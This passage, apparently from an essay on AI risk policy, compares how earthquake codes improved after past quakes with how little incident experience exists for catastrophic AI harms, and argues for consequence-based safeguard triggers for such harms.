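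The last difference is that earthquakes provide more experience to learn from. California tightened its rules for schools after Long Beach, for hospitals after San Fernando and for steel joints after Northridge. Seismologists can also use frequent small earthquakes to estimate the rate of rare large ones. Nobody has found a similar relation for AI incidents, and a catastrophic biological attack might come without any smaller ones before it. Developers would then have no experience with which to improve a probability-weighted rule, so a consequence trigger is the better choice for such harms, though they would still have no natural test of whether the safeguard works. In cybersecurity, where moderate incidents already occur, developers could start counting them and gradually give probability estimates more weight.
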